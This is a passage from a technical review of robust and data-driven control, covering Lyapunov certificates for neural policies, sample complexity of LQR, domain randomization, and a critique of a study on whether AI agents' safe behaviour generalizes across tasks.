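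Keivan and colleagues tested the method on two masses joined by a spring, with four states, two actuators and a 25 per cent error in each actuator. After five rounds of D-K iteration, its result was within 2 per cent of the one computed from the model. The computation took about 2,500 controller updates and 25 minutes on a laptop, far longer than the model-based method.

The algorithm requires an initial stabilizing controller, measurements of the full state and a simulator that accepts any w and d. It has no convergence guarantee. It also doesn't certify the learned controller, because its estimate of the gain is a lower bound. Keivan and colleagues checked the achieved bound using the true plant matrices, which someone with only a simulator could not do.

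### Certificates for neural policies

The usual certificate for a nonlinear loop is a Lyapunov function, a function U of the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never increases from one step to the next. If U strictly decreases whenever the state is away from the target, the state converges to the target. For LQR, the cost-to-go is a Lyapunov function. Nonlinear plants have no general method for constructing one, and Vernade and colleagues describe the construction as hard work that takes skill and experience.

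In 2021 Priya Donti and colleagues built a Lyapunov condition into the policy. They assume the plant has a known linear part plus an error whose size has a known bound in terms of the state and control input. Standard software finds a linear controller and a quadratic Lyapunov function that decreases under that controller for every such error. A neural network proposes an action, and a final layer replaces it with the nearest action for which the Lyapunov function falls fast enough.

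In the water tank example, suppose the model error changes the level by at most 0.3|x| at each step, and the level must shrink by at least 10 per cent per step whatever the error. This requires |x + u| ≤ 0.6|x|, so at a level of 2 the pump must remove between 0.8 and 3.2 units. If the network's output is to remove 0.5 units, the layer raises this to 0.8, but it leaves an output of 1.5 unchanged.

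Because the layer enforces the condition for any weights, training can use any algorithm without stopping for verification. Gradients can pass through the projection, so the network also learns with the layer in place. The guarantee depends on the model and its error bound, and it requires an available action that satisfies the condition. For example, a pump that moves at most 2 units per step cannot remove the 4 units that the condition requires at a level of 10.

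The projection can instead act on the controller's weights. *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems* (2021) covers uncertain nonlinear plants that the controller only partly observes. It derives convex stability conditions from IQCs and, after policy gradient steps, projects the parameters back onto the set that satisfies those conditions. This removes the need for Kretchmar's search for a new safe range, though the method still needs some information about the plant's dynamics. In experiments, the method learned stabilizing controllers from fewer samples than an ordinary policy gradient method and reached better final performance.

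A designer who has trained a network without such constraints can look for a Lyapunov function U afterwards. Checking that U decreases at sampled states proves that it decreases at the states in between only if the designer knows how quickly the one-step change in U can vary. If that change varies by at most c per unit of distance, and every state lies within h of a grid point, then a drop of more than ch at every grid point proves a drop everywhere. The designer has to treat a small neighbourhood of the target separately, because the drop approaches zero there. The check also needs the law of motion, or a model with a bounded error.

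### A probabilistic guarantee from finite data

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, set out to replace the model with a finite number of recorded runs. Let c(s) be the squared size of the state, capped at a maximum C, and let L be a learned function between zero and α₂c(s). From M runs of T steps, the method computes the average of

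L(next state) − L(current state) + α₃c(current state)

If this average is at most −ε, and the runs satisfy

T ≥ [ (α₂ + α₃)C / ε ]^(1/(1−q))

the theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the loop is stable. The number q, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly the distribution of states settles. The theorem also assumes that this distribution has a unique limit and that the runs can start anywhere near the target.

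These two conditions contradict each other. Over one run, the differences in L add up to its final value minus its initial value, which is at least −α₂C. Their average is therefore at least −α₂C/T, so ε is at most α₂C/T. But then (α₂ + α₃)C/ε is greater than T, and raising it to a power above one makes it greater still. The theorem thus requires T to be larger than itself, so no set of runs can meet its conditions. With the training settings Han and colleagues list, the formula requires at least 150,000 steps per run, but their runs have 250.

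The experiment is still useful evidence about training. Han and colleagues compared their algorithm with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, on a simulated cart-pole with four states. From several starting positions, their policy brought the cart and pole to rest, while the REINFORCE policy left the pole oscillating and did not hold the cart's position. They also point out that one cannot tell from the total reward whether a loop is stable.

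### The size of certified systems

Mannini and Rawlings's tests with up to 78 states show that the number of states is not the main obstacle when the plant is linear. Tests of neural policies on nonlinear plants have been far smaller. Donti and colleagues tried their projection on a planar quadrotor with six states. Turchetta, Keivan and Han, each with colleagues, used plants with four states, and none of these three cases had a valid certificate.

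The simulated runner HalfCheetah has 18 states, so checking a Lyapunov function on a grid with 100 points per axis would take 10³⁶ points. Projection avoids the grid but needs one linear model with an error bound that holds throughout the motion. A running robot's feet repeatedly hit and leave the ground, which changes the forces abruptly. If the bound is wide enough to include these changes, the certificate may not allow any action.

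## What worst-case design costs when the model is learned from data, from 2018 on

A certificate is useful only if its error bound is tight enough, and data can tighten the bound. When an engineer estimates a plant's coefficients from N independent experiments, the error usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Instead of guarding against the worst plant that fits the data, the engineer can then collect more data and trust the estimate.

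### Estimate the model, bound its error, design for the bound

Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, studied a linear plant with unknown matrices A and B, Gaussian noise and the LQR cost. Their scheme, Coarse-ID control, has three steps:

1. Run N experiments from rest with random control inputs, and fit estimates of A and B by least squares.
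2. Find numbers ε_A and ε_B that exceed the errors of the two estimates with high probability.
3. Design a controller that does well on the fitted model and stabilizes every plant within these errors.

For the second step they proved a bound that shrinks as 1/√N, but its constants are large. On their three-state test plant, 1,000 experiments give a bound of 3.9 on the error in B, whose true norm is 1. In practice they used the bootstrap, which simulates the fitted model many times, refits it to each simulation and records how much the estimates vary. The bootstrap bounds were about twice the true error.

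The third step applies the small-gain theorem to the errors in A and B. If h is an upper bound on the gain around the loop that they form with the fitted model, and h is below 1, the loop is stable and

cost on the true plant ≤ cost on the fitted model / (1 − h)

where cost means the square root of the average LQR cost. The designer sets a limit on h, minimises the cost on the fitted model under that limit, and searches for the best limit. This is again average cost under a worst-case bound, except that data now supply the size of the model error.

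Let K* be the optimal gain for the true plant and g the worst-case gain from disturbance to state under K*. Dean and colleagues proved that the relative excess cost is at most

5(ε_A + ε_B‖K*‖) g, provided that (ε_A + ε_B‖K*‖) g ≤ 1/5

The guaranteed excess is proportional to the error, so halving it takes four times as many experiments.

### Trusting the estimate

Certainty equivalence skips the error bound and applies the LQR formula to the estimated model as if it were exact. Mania, Tu and Recht proved in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) that, once the error is small enough, its excess cost is at most a constant times the error squared. The excess then shrinks as 1/N in the number of experiments N, so halving it takes only twice as many.

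The square appears because the cost is flat at its minimum. A small error in the model shifts the Riccati solution, and so the gain, by a proportional amount. A gain slightly off the optimum raises the cost by an amount that grows with the square of the deviation. In the water tank, overestimating the coefficient of x by 0.1 raises the average cost by 1.3 per cent, and an overestimate of 0.2 raises it by 5.2 per cent.

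The faster rate holds only when the error is much smaller. For the tank with an unknown coefficient of x, the guarantee by Dean and colleagues applies to errors of up to 0.12. The general theorem by Mania and colleagues requires an error below 0.0009, which takes about 20,000 times as much data. Both limits are pessimistic, because the true coefficient is 1 and certainty equivalence stabilizes the tank for any estimate between 0 and 2.35.

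Simulations show more clearly where the robust design does better. In the test plant of Dean and colleagues, each state grows by about 1 per cent per step without control, and the cost penalizes control effort a thousand times more heavily than deviations. LQR therefore uses just enough effort to stabilize the model, so the real plant can be unstable if the model slightly underestimates the growth. After 60 experiments of six steps each, certainty equivalence stabilized the plant in only about 80 of 100 trials. In those trials, its cost was often lower than that of the robust controllers.

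Certainty equivalence can also fail without warning, because it produces a controller whether or not that controller will work, and the engineer has to run a separate stability test to find out. The robust design problem has no solution when the uncertainty is too large, so the software reports that more data are needed.

Minimising a bound on the worst-case cost accounted for much of the lost performance. When Dean and colleagues fixed the limit on h at 0.999, which requires only guaranteed stability, the controllers performed nearly ten times better. Mania and colleagues explain that when the errors are small, this stability constraint stops binding and the design returns the certainty-equivalent controller. The original bound is loose partly because it uses only the size of the errors and ignores that they are linear and stay the same from step to step, the kind of structure that μ-analysis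 had exploited since 1982.

Mania and colleagues also proved the quadratic rate for LQG, where the controller has only noisy partial measurements. This is consistent with Doyle's counterexample because the required accuracy depends on the plant. In Doyle's example with q = σ = 1000, the actuator estimate must be accurate to about 0.1 per cent. Reducing its error from 10 to 0.1 per cent takes about 10,000 times as many experiments.

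### Averaging over plausible plants

Domain randomization trains one controller for the lowest average cost over many plants, instead of training it against an adversary that picks the plant or force that raises the cost most. The designer draws the plants from a distribution, usually by varying the masses, friction and delays in a simulator, so each plant is weighted by how plausible it is. Robotics researchers have used the method widely since 2017, and it did about as well as RARL in the earlier tests that varied the mass of simulated robots.

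If a controller is unstable on any fraction of the sampled linear plants, its average cost over an unlimited run is infinite, as in Venkataraman and Seiler's training with random actuator gains. In robot training, however, episodes end and a fall has a finite cost, so training may favor a policy that fails on rare plants if it does better on common ones.

Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, compared the three approaches. A scalar plant from their paper shows the differences:

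x(t+1) = 1.05 x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with |z|² = x² + 1000u²

Only the coefficient 1.05 is unknown. In the table below, the plausible range extends to twice the actual error on either side of the estimate. The averaging design samples the coefficient uniformly from this range. The worst-case design minimises the largest cost over the range, which here means using LQR for the fastest-growing plausible plant. The last three columns give the excess cost on the true plant.

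| Estimate | Plausible range | Certainty equivalence | Averaging | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.93 to 1.09 | unstable | 0.8% | 21% |
| 1.03 | 0.99 to 1.07 | 26% | 0.4% | 7% |
| 1.04 | 1.02 to 1.06 | 3.9% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| 1.06 | 1.04 to 1.08 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 14% |
| 1.07 | 1.03 to 1.11 | 7% | 15% | 38% |
| 1.09 | 1.01 to 1.17 | 21% | 49% | 96% |

Underestimating the growth is dangerous, while overestimating it is only wasteful. Averaging leans towards caution, but less than the worst-case design does. The worst-case design does best when the estimate is too low, and certainty equivalence when it is too high. Averaging is a sensible compromise here because the engineer does not know which way the estimate errs.

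The worst-case design that Fujinami and colleagues analyse is less cautious than the one in the table. As in regret-optimal control, it measures how far the cost for each plant exceeds the best possible cost for that plant, and minimises the largest excess. In the first row of the table, this would reduce the loss from 21 to 3 per cent.

They proved that the excess cost of this design also shrinks as 1/N, improving on the earlier rate of 1/√N. In their comparison, H measures how steeply the excess cost rises with parameter error, F is the information in one experiment, d is the number of unknown parameters, and P is the Riccati solution. The radius r describes how far the plant can vary while one LQR controller still works for every nearby plant.

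| Method | Excess cost for large N, up to a constant | Data needed before the bound holds grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | tr(HF⁻¹)/N | ‖P‖¹⁰ |
| Domain randomization | tr(HF⁻¹)/N | ‖P‖¹¹, and a power of ‖B‖ |
| Worst-case design | d‖HF⁻¹‖/N | the larger of ‖P‖⁴ and 1/r² |

No method can beat the first two methods in the middle column by more than a constant. The bound for worst-case design is about d times larger if one parameter causes nearly all the loss, and about equal if all parameters matter equally. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that this gap is real, but they have only an upper bound for worst-case design.

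The last column favours worst-case design when data are scarce, but its numbers are far from practical. In the scalar example ‖P‖ is 112, so ‖P‖⁴ is already about 160 million. The proof also does not establish that domain randomization has an advantage over certainty equivalence with little data, which remains a conjecture based on experiments.

In those experiments, both averaging and worst-case design stabilized the test plant of Dean and colleagues with less data than certainty equivalence needed. With more data, averaging overtook worst-case design and eventually matched certainty equivalence. Averaging also beat certainty equivalence on a simulated pendulum when data were scarce. One weakness is that the training algorithm skips any sampled plant that the current controller does not stabilize, so skipped plants do not influence the controller. Fujinami and colleagues also have no proof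 that the algorithm converges.

### The price of robustness against disturbances

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, asked how much average performance a robust controller loses when the model is exact. Their disturbance combines white noise with an adversarial part of limited power, as in the mixed problem of Doyle, Zhou and colleagues. The best controller is again the central H-infinity controller, with γ determined by the noise level and the adversary's power.

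They then derived upper and lower bounds on how much this controller's average cost under white noise alone exceeds LQR's. For large γ, both bounds fall as 1/γ⁴, so doubling γ cuts the excess cost by a factor of about 16. The tank's excess cost follows this pattern.

| γ | Actual worst-case gain | Average cost above LQR |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.66 | 3.4% |
| 4 | 1.84 | 0.16% |
| 8 | 1.89 | 0.009% |

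Two properties of the plant make robustness expensive. One is poor controllability, meaning that some direction of the state takes a lot of control effort to move. Lee and colleagues illustrate it with

x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + ρx₂(t) and x₂(t+1) = x₂(t) + u(t), with disturbances in both

The control input reaches x₁ only through x₂. When ρ is small, a controller that guards against pushes on x₁ has to move x₂ a long way, and the gap between the robust controller and LQR widens. Poor controllability raises the upper bound, while the lower bound rises with how easily disturbances move the state under LQR. The lower bound applies only to this family of controllers, so it does not prove that the gap must be as large for every robust controller.

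In a simulation of a Boeing 747's pitch and speed control, the robust controller performed nearly as well as LQR under white noise. When the mean of the noise drifted slowly, it outperformed LQR, the pure H-infinity controller and a mixed design. The theory and both examples assume a fully measured state. With a noisy sensor, worst-case design can reduce performance much more, as it did for the continuous-time tank.

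The 1/γ⁴ rate helps to explain why guaranteeing stability sacrifices so little performance once data are plentiful. By the small-gain theorem, a worst-case gain below 1/δ guarantees stability under a model error of size δ. As δ shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, the designer can raise γ in proportion to √N, and the performance loss from the guarantee falls as 1/N². The loss from estimation error falls only as 1/N, so for large N the guarantee adds almost nothing to it. In the tank example, the guarantee adds no loss once the error is below 0.53, because LQR already stays stable under such errors.

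This argument requires that the error shrink with data. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) states that Coarse-ID control requires the true plant to lie in the estimated uncertainty set. If the model omits dynamics, such as a delay, the plant can lie outside that set however many experiments the engineer runs. Fujinami and colleagues likewise assume that the model's equations have the right form. They leave open what happens when the form is wrong, though such errors may explain much of domain randomization's success on robots. The case for a worst-case margin is therefore strongest when experiments are few or when the model leaves something out.

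### Does robustness transfer to new tasks?

Robustness can also be harder to learn when one controller has to serve many tasks. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that AI agents often carry out unfamiliar tasks competently but not safely. They argue that the rule linking a task to its safe execution is more complex than the rule linking it to execution alone.

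Their theory uses a linear plant in which the task is the weight matrix Q. A learner sees the best controller for some values of Q and has to infer it for others. In the unsafe version the best controller is LQR, and in the safe version it is the controller with the lowest worst-case gain. The Lipschitz constant of each rule is the largest change in the controller per unit change in Q, and rules with a large constant are generally harder to learn from examples. The main theorem states

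constant of the safe rule ≥ α³ / [ ‖A‖(2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖) ] × constant of the unsafe rule

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how far the extreme values of A, B and R coincide in one direction of the state.

The factor can be arbitrarily large, but it can also be below one, in which case the theorem does not show that safety is harder. The proof assumes that A, B, R and the noise matrix commute, and that A, B and the noise matrix are symmetric. It also requires ‖A‖ to be below a bound that is never more than 0.41, so without control every deviation must shrink by more than half at each step. This rules out the water tank and the upright pendulum. Slutzky and colleagues found a larger constant for the safe rule in simulations of four-state plants, even when these conditions failed.

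A one-state example shows what the constant captures. The plant is x(t+1) = 0.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with |z|² = qx² + u² and u = −Kx.

| Task weight q | K for LQR | K for the lowest worst-case gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.015 | 0.10 |
| 0.16 | 0.028 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.068 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.101 | 0.20 |

The safe rule's Lipschitz constant is six times larger, although the theorem's factor here is only 0.83. But the safe rule is steep only up to q = 0.16 and flat above that. A learner with examples above q = 0.16 would predict new ones in that range perfectly. A larger Lipschitz constant therefore shows that the rule is harder somewhere, but not that it is harder for most tasks.

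The experiments measure generalization directly. In each, a learner imitates a safe or an unsafe teacher, and the error is the distance between the learner's outputs and the teacher's. The scale of the error differs between settings, so errors can be compared only within a setting.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear plant, ten states | lowest worst-case gain | 2.2 | 4,018 |
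| | LQR | 1.4 | 34 |
| Simulated quadcopter | avoids forbidden regions | 0.61 | 145 |
| | withstands an adversarial force | 0.71 | 194 |
| | ignores safety | 0.33 | 25 |
| Language model, customer records | follows safety rules | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| | ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The quadcopter has to reach a target position, and one safe teacher trained against an adversarial force, as in RARL. In the last setting, a Llama model with one billion parameters imitated GPT-5.2 on tasks in customer-management software, such as creating an account. The safe teacher's instructions included warning the user about invalid email addresses and not saving personal information without notice.

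These results support the claim that safe behaviour was harder to transfer in these settings. The linear theorem adds little evidence that the claim holds for language models. It defines safety as a low gain from disturbances, while much of the language model's task is following rules about particular actions. Slutzky and colleagues did not measure a Lipschitz constant for the language model, and nothing in its task corresponds to the matrices in the theorem.

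The gap also has simpler possible explanations. The situations in which a safe teacher behaves differently may be rare in training, so the learner may have seen too few examples. For the quadcopter, the route to a new target may pass forbidden regions that no training route came near. Imitation error also does not measure safety violations, since an agent can depart from its teacher's wording and still follow the rule. An experiment that gave the safe learner more varied tasks and counted violations could help separate the effect of too few examples from that of the inherent complexity the theorem describes.
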